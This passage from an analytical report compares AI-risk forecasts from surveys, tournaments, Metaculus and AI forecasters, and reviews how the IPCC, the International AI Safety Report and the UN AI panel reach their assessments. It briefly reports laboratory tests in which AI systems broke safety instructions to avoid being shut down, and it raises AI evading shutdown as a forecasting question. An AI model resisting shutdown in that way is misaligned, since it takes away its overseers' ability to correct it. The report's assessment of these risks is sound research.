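This result is evidence against a strong link between skill and beliefs about risk, but it doesn't rule out a weaker one. Participants were about equally accurate, and 38 questions measure skill only roughly. If only a quarter of the variation in their scores reflected real skill, a true correlation of 0.4 would show up as 0.2.

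There is also reason to expect only a weak link between accuracy on short-range questions and accuracy about extinction. Predicting next year's score on a mathematics test mostly requires judging a trend. Predicting extinction requires judging whether AI systems will act against people's wishes, whether anyone will notice in time and what governments will do about it, and test scores have little bearing on those questions. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), a few months before the XPT began, that forecasting tournaments suit the subject badly because feedback is slow and good short-range stand-ins for the long-run outcome are hard to find.

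Waiting longer doesn't do much to show whose extinction forecasts are better if the only evidence is that people are still alive. In the XPT, superforecasters put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and experts put it at 3%. Survival to 2100 is therefore only 1.03 times as likely under the superforecasters' forecast as under the experts' (99.62% divided by 97%).

Better evidence would come from events on the way to the disputed outcome. The next large group of XPT questions resolves in 2030, and one is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Experts gave this 9% and superforecasters 1%. If he does, that will favour the experts by 9 to 1 on a matter much closer to the risk than a test score is. If he doesn't, the superforecasters will gain hardly anything, since they gave that outcome 99% and the experts gave it 91%. Other 2030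 questions cover employment and software's share of the American economy, and the results would show whether forecasters understand AI's effects and not only its abilities.

A forecaster who had been right about several steps towards a catastrophe would deserve more trust about the remaining ones, although even a perfect record in 2030 would leave seventy years of the forecast untested. An aggregator can prepare now by asking its members about the final outcome and about steps towards it, such as whether an AI system will evade an attempt to shut it down.

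### How the choice of group changes the answer

Forecasters' accuracy can't yet show who is right about the long run, so the result depends heavily on whom the organisers invite. The medians below are only roughly comparable because they come from surveys with different questions.

| Group | Extinction or permanent loss of human power | Year for human-level AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI conference authors (ESPAI, December 2024) | 10%, with no time limit | 2042 |
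| AI experts (XPT; LEAP in 2026) | 3% by 2100, extinction only | 2050, if it comes by 2100 |
| Superforecasters (XPT; LEAP in 2026) | 0.38% by 2100, extinction only | 2047, if it comes by 2100 |
| AI safety leaders (February 2026) | 25% by 2100 | 2033 |

The last row is from the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, which questioned attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting about threats to humanity's survival. The row covers the 59 respondents who agreed to have their answers shared. Their estimate appears to include extinction from any cause, but that can't explain much of the gap, because few people think causes other than AI are nearly that likely.

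The respondents have probably thought about the subject more than any other group in the table, but they also chose their careers because they were convinced of the danger. One commenter on the survey pointed out that people who think AGI is very far away seldom become AI safety leaders, and that people concerned mainly with present harms tend to call themselves AI ethicists and wouldn't attend such a summit. Although the 25% median is a fair report of what this community believes, it would be a poor estimate of what an open-minded person would conclude after studying the arguments, because the people who studied them and were unconvinced mostly went to work on something else.

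Conference authors have roughly the opposite problem, since many know a lot about AI but little about the arguments that it is dangerous. Field (2025) tried to measure this in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* by emailing 1,090 people, mostly NeurIPS authors. The 111 who replied rated how well they knew several AI safety terms and how far they agreed with nine statements about AI.

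One of the terms was "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. Only 21% of respondents knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. The more familiar people were with it, the less they agreed that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated. The difference was larger for "scalable oversight", meaning ways for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Of those who knew that term, 15% thought people could always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others.

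Field concludes that some scepticism about AI risk may come from not having read the research. The data are compatible with this, but are weaker evidence for it than they seem. The correlation between familiarity with instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that risks are overstated was only 0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. People who are already worried are also more likely to read about safety, which could also produce this correlation.

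A few respondents could have produced most of the correlation. About 9% of those who gave their occupation were AI safety researchers, most of them recruited from the fellowship where Field did the work. Their nine average ratings are all multiples of one-seventh, so there were probably only seven of them. On a five-point scale, their average agreement that risks are overstated was 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. If they also rated their familiarity with instrumental convergence two points higher than everyone else did, that alone would produce a correlation of about 0.2, even if familiarity made no difference among the other respondents.

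Field also ran a small experiment that could have separated cause from effect. Each respondent read one of four passages, including a warning by the AI researcher Stuart Russell and a magazine article that didn't mention extinction, and then rated the statements again. Opinions barely changed, and the differences between passages were too small to distinguish from chance. Five minutes of reading may be too little. But the superforecasters in the XPT heard the case for AI risk over four months and hardly changed their views either, so ignorance of the arguments can't be the whole explanation.

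The respondents were less divided than two of the headline numbers suggest. 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that these risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. It is sensible to hold both views, and a single question about the probability of doom would not identify the people who do.

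Some experts are missing because they object to the survey itself. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to answer the AI Impacts questions because he thought many of them took the existential-risk perspective for granted. His refusal shows that a survey can lose well-informed sceptics through its wording, and a higher fee wouldn't bring them back. One case doesn't show how many others felt the same way.

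Professional background doesn't always matter this much. LEAP's economists and computer scientists mostly agreed, so adding more economists would probably change its medians very little. National security officials might change them more. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026) reports a survey of 111 such people, conducted with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. Most expected AGI-like systems within a few years, and over half considered the risk of losing control of AI to be at or above the level they would accept. These opinions concern both what is likely and what risk is acceptable, and officials have a better claim to be asked about acceptable risk than about likelihood.

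An aggregator should choose its groups to fit each question. For the next few years of AI progress, the record slightly favours AI experts over superforecasters, and the median of many people over any individual. No group has a track record on extinction, and the most useful additions there would be people who know the safety arguments well and reject them. Samples of safety leaders include few such people, and they are hard to identify in samples of conference authors. Asking every respondent a few questions about their familiarity with AI safety, as Field did, would at least let readers see whether informed sceptics give different reasons from uninformed ones.

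### Metaculus and its open crowd

Metaculus avoids most of these choices because anyone can join. It combines all the forecasts on a question into a Community Prediction. On a yes-or-no question, this is a median that gives recent forecasts more weight, so people who made a forecast years ago and never updated it have little influence. Suppose five people forecast 10%, 20%, 30%, 60% and 70%, and the last two forecasts are the most recent. The ordinary median is 30%, but it rises to 60% if the two recent forecasts count double.

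Giving more weight to recent predictions keeps the overall forecast current, but it also gives more influence to whoever is paying attention at the time. When AI is in the headlines, those people may be the ones most excited about it.

In a review of its own record on AI, Metaculus found that its crowd of forecasters clearly beat naive baselines. It rejected a claim that its performance on yes-or-no questions was "near chance", arguing that a Brier score of 0.207 is not like tossing a coin, which would score 0.25. Metaculus's description and the one it rejected are both a bit strong. Someone who always gives the likelier answer a 71% chance, and is right 71% of the time, would score about the same. Forecasts that accurate are useful but far from reliable. The forecasters did better on questions that asked for a number or a date.

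Metaculus's best-known AI forecast is the date of the first general AI system, which must, among other things, pass a long Turing test and assemble a model car. The median fell from the 2050s at the start of 2022 to the early 2030s in 2023, and has stayed near there since. ESPAI's date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier in roughly the same period. The Metaculus forecasters and the conference authors may both have responded sensibly to ChatGPT and GPT-4, or both may have been carried along by the same excitement. The Metaculus question hasn't resolved, so the site's good record on other questions is only indirect evidence that this forecast is accurate.

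### Have machines caught up with superforecasters?

An aggregator may soon have to decide whether to include AI forecasts alongside human ones. AI forecasters are usually language models with software that has them search for information, divide a question into parts and combine several estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute tests them on ForecastBench, a set of questions whose answers nobody knows yet, and compares their forecasts with those superforecasters made in July 2024.

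Language models have quickly improved at forecasting. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) tested them on 464 Metaculus questions and found that the best apparently beat the human crowd but did significantly worse than expert forecasters. In October 2025 the best model on ForecastBench had a Brier score of 0.101, against 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* projected that models would match superforecasters in late 2026. Metaculus (2026) projected in February that models would overtake its professional forecasters by mid-2027.

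In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that the gap had probably closed. Its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from the start-up Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. For Cassi's system the p-value was 0.41, meaning that if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the one observed would arise by chance 41% of the time. The data therefore fit equal accuracy, but they may also fit a modest lead for either side. The institute acknowledged this, and warned that its comparison with forecasts from 2024 becomes less reliable as time passes.

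Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, replied eight days later. Its main objections, made in *Not So Fast* and two earlier articles, concern the human baseline, the questions and copying.

The human baseline is the most serious problem. The superforecasters answered once, largely alone, whereas they normally work in teams and revise their forecasts as news arrives. The models have kept improving, and they answered different questions, so the Forecasting Research Institute has to adjust for difficulty before it can compare the scores. A reader of the institute's 2025 article made the opposite complaint, that the comparison is unfair to a single model because the human score is the median of a crowd, which is usually more accurate than any one member. Both complaints are reasonable, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

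Half of ForecastBench's questions come from data series such as share prices, and the other half from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. The institute considers the market questions a better test of judgement, and Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters on those too. But one of the institute's examples of a market question is whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, which Good Judgment says is really a data question. Good Judgment also says that superforecasters on LEAP had raised the same worry months earlier, and had warned that a benchmark which keeps testing new systems will eventually produce a winner by luck.

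The objection about copying arises because ForecastBench shows forecasters the market's current price, which is already a good forecast. GPT-4.5 submitted the exact market price on 26 of 122 questions, and its forecasts correlated with market prices at 0.994, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) calculates what a forecaster would score by copying every price. The scale below gives 100 for perfect foresight and 50 for always answering 50%.

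| Forecaster | Score on market questions |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price shown | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |

Of the 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the price they had been given. Most AI forecasters would have scored better by copying the price, so Good Judgment's suspicion that they copied it doesn't fit them. Copying can't explain Cassi's result either, because even a system that looked up the live price on the day it submitted would have scored only about 72. The superforecasters also saw the prices, so they had the same advantage.

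Luck could explain some of Cassi's lead over the market. Dominus found that no entry clearly beats the market price after correcting for testing 527 entries, but argued that Cassi deserves a separate, more lenient test because the institute had already singled it out. The institute singled it out because it topped the same leaderboard, so the more lenient test doesn't remove the effect of luck. The superforecasters' score is also uncertain, because only 57 of their market questions have resolved.

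Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system did no better than the market. Superforecasters beat the market. For instance, their forecast stayed at 100% before a cut in September 2025, while the market was in the low 90s. When an event happens, a forecast of 100% has a Brier score 0.0064 better than a forecast of 92%, so it would take many such decisions to establish a real advantage.

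Live contests avoid the problem of an old baseline. In July 2026 Metaculus users gave a 15% chance that a bot would win the summer Metaculus Cup, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. A bot won, and others came second and fifth, as Hindustan Times reported. But the Cup has only about fifty questions, and Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies, describes such results as more like exhibition matches than strict tests. Good Judgment pointed out in July 2026 that Metaculus's professionals had led by a large margin in every regular Metaculus contest against bots. In Wilson's results for that summer's round, however, their lead could have been due to chance.

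The best AI systems are probably about as accurate as a good human forecaster on questions that resolve within months and have plenty of public data. Nobody has shown that they match a team of superforecasters working together as usual. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn of 2026, which would update the old baseline. If the participants again answer once and alone, the round still won't show how AI systems compare with such a team.

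### What would be left for a human panel

If machines match the best human forecasters on short-range questions, an aggregator has little reason to pay a large panel for those forecasts. When Scott Alexander asked an AI forecaster whether colds would become half as common in the United States by 2040, the answer took five minutes and cost $8. Its estimate was 7%, a rival system's was 8.8% and a human superforecaster's was 5–10%. The agreement suggests that a reader who would have trusted the human has no obvious reason to reject the machines, though it doesn't show that any of them is right.

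Many of the questions that matter most to an aggregator are conditional, meaning they concern how likely one thing is if another happens. LEAP's estimates of catastrophe under slow and rapid progress are examples. About a year before *The AI Forecasting Agenda* appeared, the institute tested AI systems on conditional questions, and they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Specialists whom Alexander consulted thought the systems had improved since then but were still behind top superforecasters.

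Questions about causes are harder still. A government wants to know whether a safety law would reduce the risk, but countries that pass such laws may differ from others in many ways, so comparing them can mislead. The institute is using Freeciv, a computer game about building civilisations, to test how well AI systems handle such questions. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes. Nobody can do that with a real law, so success in the game would be encouraging but indirect evidence that AI systems can predict a law's effects.

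AI systems, like people, also seem to underestimate AI progress. Telling a system to assume that AI will advance quickly doesn't correct this. According to the institute's staff, the system then raises its numbers on every question about AI without working out what follows from that assumption.

AI forecasting tools give estimates even for the distant future, where the evidence is thinnest. In *A New AI Forecasting Tool, BAAJA, and Spanish Elections*, Hanania describes trying Metaculus's Autocast on whether AI will kill 80% of humanity by 2100. Alexander asked two systems how likely the United States and China were to sign a treaty to slow AI down, checked by monitoring data centres, and they estimated 1% and 2.2%. He supports such a treaty, and decided that the question was outside what the systems are good at. He may well be right, but he admits that it looks bad to reject the systems'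 estimates the first time they contradict his view. A panel of people would at least have given reasons from several sides, and he could have argued with them.

No forecasting system, however accurate, can replace a survey when the purpose is to find out what experts believe. A regulator who needs AI researchers to cooperate with a new testing standard, for example, has to know how many of them think it is sensible. Some experts, particularly those inside AI companies, also know things that are not yet public. A forecast of AI progress from a system built by xAI or Google DeepMind would raise the same worry about commercial stakes as a forecast from the head of either company.

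A panel could therefore leave most short-range forecasts to machines and spend its members' time on conditional questions, distant risks and the reasons for disagreement. It would still have to ask them some questions that resolve soon, even if a machine could answer more cheaply, because otherwise nobody would learn which members are worth listening to.

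## How do scientific panels agree on a written assessment?

A scientific panel, unlike a survey team, has to agree on the wording of its assessment. Most proposals for an AI panel borrow their procedure from the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel. According to Bommasani, the IPCC produced six major assessments in its first 37 years.

### How the IPCC writes a report

A full assessment goes through five stages:

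1. Governments agree on an outline and nominate experts, as do organisations with observer status.
2. A bureau of scientists chooses the authors, mainly for their expertise but also for a balance of regions, sexes and disciplines.
3. The authors assess published research in three working groups, which cover the physical science, the effects of climate change and ways of limiting it.
4. Outside experts comment on the first draft, experts and governments on the second, and governments on the summary for policymakers.
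5. Government delegates approve the summary line by line at a meeting with the authors, and accept the full report as a whole.

Governments find it harder to dismiss a report as the work of outsiders if they could nominate its authors. The bureau, which governments elect, then chooses the authors. But nomination takes months and may miss good researchers whose governments dislike their views.

The authors meet repeatedly and try to settle disagreements by discussion. If they can't, they may describe the competing interpretations in the text. Each chapter also has review editors, who check that the authors have considered every substantive comment and that the chapter reflects genuine controversies (InterAcademy Partnership, 2025). An author who wants to ignore a criticism therefore has to justify that to the review editors.

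This safeguard has failed at least once. The IPCC claimed in its 2007 assessment that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. No sound evidence supported that date, and reviewers had queried the passage. In 2010 the UN Secretary-General and the IPCC's chair asked the InterAcademy Council, an association of science academies, to examine the whole process. IPCC (2011) sets out the changes that followed, which dealt with the quality of review and the running of approval sessions, among other things. By 2013 the panel had amended its 1999 procedures seven times, according to IPCC (2013).

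Review is also slow. An older edition of the IPCC's *Procedures for the Preparation, Review, Acceptance, Adoption, Approval, and Publication* allows eight weeks for expert review and requires at least six. If all three rounds took eight weeks, commenting alone would take about five and a half months. That delay matters little for a science that changes slowly, but an AI report could be out of date before its reviewers had finished. The UN's AI panel cites a study in which the length of software tasks that AI can complete doubled every four to seven months.

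In the last and most unusual stage, governments accept the report and approve its summary. Acceptance, as IPCC (2018) defines it, means that they consider the report comprehensive, objective and balanced without having discussed every line. To approve the summary, they have to discuss every line and agree to it. A government that has done so can't easily claim later that the science is one-sided, which is probably the main reason the IPCC has so much authority in climate negotiations.

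The IPCC's need for consensus makes its summaries less candid, because one determined delegation can hold up a sentence for hours. Authors can block a change that contradicts the full report, but they have less power over omissions, so an accurate summary can still leave out something its readers need. In 2014, for example, the draft summary on limiting climate change included figures that grouped countries' emissions by income. Governments meeting in Berlin removed the figures, which stayed in the full report, but far fewer people read that.

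### Words with numbers attached

The IPCC also tells its authors which words to use for uncertainty. One scale runs from "very low confidence" to "very high confidence" and depends on how good the evidence is and how far experts agree about it. The other scale expresses probability:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
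| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The IPCC's 2021 report concluded with high confidence that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the planet by 2.5 to 4°C, a range it rated as likely. Confidence in an estimate is separate from the likelihood it states. Someone could be very confident that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, but have low confidence in a claim that AI has a 50% chance of matching people by 2040.

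With these terms, authors can't hide a disagreement behind a vague word. If one author puts an outcome at 40% and another at 80%, they can't both accept "likely", so they have to discuss the gap or report it. The ranges are still wide, so "likely" alone could mean 70% or 95%.

An AI panel could adopt the same table of likelihood terms, but it would have less evidence for choosing among them. Climate scientists can draw on physical models and long temperature records. For many questions about AI, a panel would have to ask its own members for probabilities and pool them. That would be a small expert elicitation, with the same problems of wording, selection and pooling as a survey. The probabilities might be poor, but readers would at least know what the panel meant by each term.

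### The International AI Safety Report

The governments that met at Bletchley Park in November 2023 wanted an assessment much faster than the IPCC produces them. An interim version of the International AI Safety Report came out in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025, 14 months after the summit. Yoshua Bengio chairs the report, and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, provides the secretariat.

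According to Bommasani, 96 experts contributed to the 2025 edition. They included an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the European Union, the UN and the OECD. The advisers comment on drafts, but the writers, led by the chair, have full discretion over the text. Governments cannot remove sentences from the text and do not hold a session to approve it.

This saves a lot of time and prevents the kind of bargaining seen in Berlin. It also means no government has committed itself to the findings. A minister who dislikes a passage can say the country's nominee only advised on it, whereas a climate minister would have to explain why their own delegation had approved the wording.

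The writers also have more freedom in choosing sources. They may use work that has not passed peer review, in which other researchers check a paper before publication. They judge a source by its originality, its impact and how openly it describes its methods, limitations and opposing views. A report limited to peer-reviewed papers would miss most of what researchers had learned about the newest models. But this freedom makes the report depend more on the judgement of the writers and the chair, and readers can't tell how many of them agreed because there is no approval session or published vote.

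Panels mostly report dissent by describing what researchers disagree about, without naming the dissenters or giving their number. Readers need a survey to find out how large the minority is.

Because even yearly editions proved too slow, the team published two short updates in October and November 2025, one on new capabilities and their implications for risk and the other on safeguards. The second full edition followed in February 2026.

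That edition describes several ways AI could develop by 2030. Progress could slow down or level off because of shortages of data or energy, continue at its present rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI systems begin to speed up AI research. The edition describes all of these as plausible but gives no probabilities.

A researcher who gives dramatic acceleration a 5% chance and one who gives it 60% could both accept this passage. It will look correct in 2030 almost whatever happens, so nobody can score it the way they can score a Metaculus forecast. It also doesn't help a government decide how much money or effort to put into preparing for each outcome.

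Bengio would probably reply that governments should prepare for every scenario. At the launch of the UN panel's report in July 2026, he told reporters that decisions have to be robust to whichever scenario comes true, and that he was agnostic about how soon AI might take over AI research, according to the UN's transcript. This is reasonable advice for cheap precautions, but one that costs billions might be worth taking if the scenario it guards against has a 60% chance of happening and not if the chance is 5%.

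The IPCC provides a partial precedent for leaving probabilities out. It doesn't estimate how likely each path of future emissions is, partly because emissions depend on what governments choose to do, but it does give probabilities for outcomes within each path. In its 2021 report, for example, warming by the end of the century is very likely to be 2.1 to 3.5°C on an intermediate path. The pace of AI is also partly a choice, and the AI Safety Report could likewise give the probability of particular harms under slow and under rapid progress. Experts have already answered such questions in LEAP's survey on major risks.

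### The UN's panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI on 26 August 2025, adopting the resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) without a vote. The panel must write a yearly report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, and may add thematic briefs. Its mandate excludes military uses of AI, such as autonomous weapons.

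An open call for members drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, according to the UN's *FAQ*. The Secretary-General recommended 40 people, 19 women and 21 men, and the Assembly appointed them for terms from February 2026 to February 2029. According to Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*, the third draft of the resolution had tightened the membership rules by limiting each nationality to two members, barring UN employees and making disclosure of conflicts of interest mandatory.

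This time the Assembly voted, because the United States insisted. The result was 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. About 70 of the 193 member states took no part. The American delegation called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate and competence. Ukraine supported the panel but worried that an expert nominated by Russia had a conflict of interest.

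The United States voted no, which matters more than the wide margin suggests because, by the panel's own figures, the country has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters. A climate panel opposed by the largest emitter would have a similar problem. Its science could be just as good, but the government best placed to act on it would have an excuse not to.

Members have to disclose financial, professional and personal interests that could create a conflict, but they don't have to give them up. The UN's *Panel Members* lists people who work at Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce and Sberbank, a Russian bank that develops AI. All members serve in a personal capacity and promise not to take instructions from a government or anyone else. An employee can keep that promise and still see AI much as their colleagues do, so disclosure helps readers judge possible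 bias but doesn't remove it.

At their first meeting, on 3 March 2026, the members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa as co-chairs. Ressa is a Filipino journalist who shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize. Neither the UN nor its member states review or approve the panel's findings. UN staff help with drafting, but they answer to the panel on content.

Bengio defended this separation at the launch, saying that mixing facts with preferences distorts the truth. He added that people who had seen the political wrangling over IPCC summaries had advised the panel to keep the two apart. Governments discuss policy in a separate forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where the panel presents its report. The panel therefore adopted the IPCC's idea of a global assessment without its best-known step, in which governments approve the summary line by line.

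### What forty people agreed on in three months

The *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) came out on 1 July, less than four months after the panel's first meeting. The members met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. Ressa said the writing took about a month and a half. The panel left wider consultation with outside experts until after the report, and plans to publish its first comprehensive report in 2027, according to the UN (2026).

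One main finding is that AI is improving faster than people can measure or govern it. For example, the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions meant to be very hard for AI, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. Another is that nobody can reliably keep highly autonomous AI systems under control. The members cite laboratory tests in which systems broke their safety instructions to avoid being shut down.

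The members agreed much less about jobs. In the United States, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI fell by roughly 15% relative to others, while Danish data show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The panel takes this contrast as evidence that the same technology has different effects under different institutions. That may be right, but the American figure covers only young workers in exposed jobs, so the results could differ even if the two countries had identical institutions. The panel is more cautious in its closing chapter, where it says the research doesn't yet allow a clear conclusion about the labour market.

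That chapter is the clearest statement of uncertainty in the report. It lists seven areas where the panel cannot draw confident conclusions, including economy-wide productivity, the environment and how much AI helps people make biological weapons. A government could use this list alone to identify confident claims it should distrust.

Elsewhere the panel has no equivalent of the IPCC's scales. In the executive summary, it warns that the gap between AI's abilities and the management of its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", but doesn't indicate how likely that is. The panel usually presents disagreement as a pair of conflicting studies or a range of forecasts, and readers can't tell whether the members themselves were divided.

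Ressa told reporters that the report was "the minimum we all agree on", because the most contested findings had needed the most evidence and negotiation. The disclaimer at the front claims only a "broad consensus" and adds that no member has to endorse every point. Ressa's description would let a reader assume that all 40 members endorsed each sentence, but the disclaimer does not, and the panel doesn't mark the sentences that some members rejected.

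Working quickly also led the panel to make mistakes. It cites a large survey of experts on total factor productivity, the growth in output that extra labour and capital don't explain. The main text gives the median forecast of AI's contribution as roughly 1.2% a year by 2030, but a footnote gives 1.2% as the economists' forecast for all total factor productivity growth, much of which could happen without AI.

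The difference is large, since 1.2% a year adds up to about 6% over five years. The same passage includes a conservative estimate that AI will add less than 1% over ten years. A reader who skipped the footnote would conclude that the typical economist expects AI to add at least six times as much in half the time.

The report also contains smaller errors. The executive summary gives the share of 2018 jobs that were new compared with 1945 as over 60%, while the economy chapter gives roughly 60%, for the United States only, compared with 1940. None of these errors undermines the main findings, but a round of outside review would probably have caught them. Even with a few weeks of review, the panel would still have been much faster than the IPCC.

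### The Oxford proposal

While governments were still negotiating, three researchers connected with the University of Oxford had suggested a different design, intended to combine scientific rigour with political legitimacy (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025, *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*). Governments might ignore a good report by independent scientists, but people might not believe one agreed by government delegates.

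The proposal would separate states from experts but give each some power over the other. A council of 40 states would approve the experts and the final report. A committee of 15 to 20 experts would write the report, using work from four groups of specialists on AI's capabilities and risks, its impacts, access to AI, and sustainable development.

| | Oxford proposal | UN panel |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves the experts | A council of 40 states | The General Assembly |
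| Number of experts | 75 to 100, including the four groups | 40 |
| Current ties to companies or governments | Not allowed on the main committee; up to three people with industry or civil society ties in each group | Allowed, but members must disclose conflicts of interest |
| Who can change the final text | The experts, or two-thirds of the council | The panel |
| How dissent appears | Footnotes, plus a norm of including every credible position | Descriptions in the text and a general disclaimer |
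| Publications | A yearly report, half-yearly reports from each group and special reports | A yearly report and thematic briefs |

The most original part is the voting rule, under which the experts' wording would stand unless two-thirds of the council, or 27 of its 40 states, voted to change it. Any state could add a footnote explaining why it disagreed. Under the IPCC's rules, by contrast, a few delegations can weaken a sentence, and readers of the summary may never find out that a stronger version existed.

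However, the council would also need a two-thirds majority to approve the report as a whole, so fourteen states could block it. Morse and colleagues don't explain what would happen next. A rule that the report comes out anyway, with the objections attached, would fix this. It would also have been a sensible way to handle disagreements over particular findings, though probably not the American objection, which was to the panel's existence rather than to anything it had written.

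The UN's panel is more independent of governments, but less independent of companies, than the Oxford proposal by Morse and colleagues would have made it. The proposal would have barred from the main committee anyone currently employed by a company or government, or earning significant consulting income from one, but allowed former employees to join. At least five current members of the UN's panel would have been ineligible because they work at AI companies or Sberbank.

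Excluding company employees can deprive a panel of useful knowledge. The panel complains that developers know far more about their systems than outsiders do, and employees may notice a mistake that a professor would miss. But their duty of confidentiality often prevents them from sharing the information a panel lacks. Morse and colleagues proposed collecting the industry's knowledge through an advisory council of company representatives, which would meet the experts at least three times a year. That seems better, because companies could still provide information and correct errors without their staff having a say over the final wording.

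The larger number of experts also looks like an advantage given the errors in the preliminary report, for which forty people with other jobs had to cover topics from crop forecasts to cyberattacks. The resolution allows the panel to form working groups and consult outsiders, so it could adopt much of this part of the proposal without going back to the General Assembly.

The norm of including every credible position makes agreement easier, because nobody has to abandon a view to get the report finished. But someone must still decide which positions are credible, and a list that doesn't show how much support each position has could make a view held by two researchers look as common as one held by two thousand. A panel could avoid this second problem by citing survey results next to the arguments, where suitable surveys exist.

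### Two assessments with one chair

Bengio's two assessments overlap considerably, since both cover how capable AI is, how well people can test it and whether they can control it. The UN's panel covers a wider range of subjects, including health, farming, languages and children's rights, while the International AI Safety Report goes into more detail on the risks of general-purpose AI and how to manage them.

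Agreement between the two reports is weak confirmation at best, because the UN panel relies on the other report for several of its central claims. The panel's preliminary report lists the February 2026 edition of the other report twice in its references, under different numbers. The shared claims include the "evidence dilemma", in which governments must act before the evidence is complete or risk acting too late, and the claim that assurance of AI safety largely depends on developers' goodwill. If the other report is wrong on one of these points, the panel's is probably wrong too.

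A shared chair adds to this risk, although he is only one of the UN panel's 40 members and has a co-chair from a very different profession. He also makes the two reports less likely to contradict each other by accident. Bommasani thinks this kind of fragmentation is a real danger. He argues that parallel projects usually help research even when they repeat each other, but can harm an effort to form a consensus, which aims for one collective view where possible.

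Morse and colleagues wanted an institution to connect the reports. Under their plan, the UK's AI Security Institute would have been vice-chair of the UN's group on capabilities and risks, so that the two teams could align their schedules and perhaps merge their reports. The UN instead relies on one person, Bengio, for that connection, which could end when his term does in February 2029, or earlier.

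There are good reasons to keep both the UN's panel and the International AI Safety Report. The panel reaches governments that had no part in the Bletchley process, and it cites an estimate that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in major discussions of AI governance. The Safety Report doesn't depend on votes in the General Assembly, so it could continue if American opposition weakened the panel. The panel's reports and the Safety Report also come out at different times of year. The panel is next due to report to governments at the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, according to Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026).

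The UN's panel would add most if it cited the International AI Safety Report for the basic facts about AI's capabilities and spent its time on subjects that report covers thinly, such as the effects of AI in poorer countries. On the few questions where governments most need a second opinion, such as whether anyone can keep advanced AI under control, it could ask members who had no role in the other report to examine the evidence separately. Governments could then learn something from whether the two groups agreed.

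## Who pays for these bodies, and who controls what they publish?

Governments appoint the UN panel's members but have no say in its text. No government supervises the surveys and forecasting platforms, but they need funders, and AI Impacts also has a host organisation. A funder, host or government could influence a result at six points:

1. Choosing the questions. A funder worried about extinction might pay for five questions about it and none about new medicines.
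2. Choosing the experts. AI safety leaders give much higher estimates of the risk than superforecasters do, so the guest list can largely settle the answer.
3. Seeing the results early. Someone who knows them months in advance can ask for changes or prepare a campaign.
4. Approving the text. A sponsor with this right can remove a finding it dislikes.
5. Withholding the data. Without the data, nobody else can check the calculation or try another pooling rule.
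6. Ending the money. A funder can stop paying after an unwelcome report, and staff may write more cautiously because they know this.

None of this requires anyone to falsify an answer. The first and last of these are the hardest for outsiders to detect, because datasets cover only the questions that were asked, and funders seldom have to explain why they didn't renew a grant.

| | AI Impacts | Forecasting Research Institute | Metaculus | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
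|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Project inside a charity | Charity | Company | Report commissioned by the UK government | Body created by the General Assembly |
| Board or host | Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | Its own board | No host | UK AI Security Institute, as secretariat | UN, which provides staff |
| Main funders or backers | Coefficient Giving, Survival and Flourishing Fund | Coefficient Giving | Coefficient Giving, paying clients | UK government | UN |
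| Who chooses the questions | Survey team | Staff | Staff, users and clients | Chair and writers | General Assembly sets the scope, panel does the rest |
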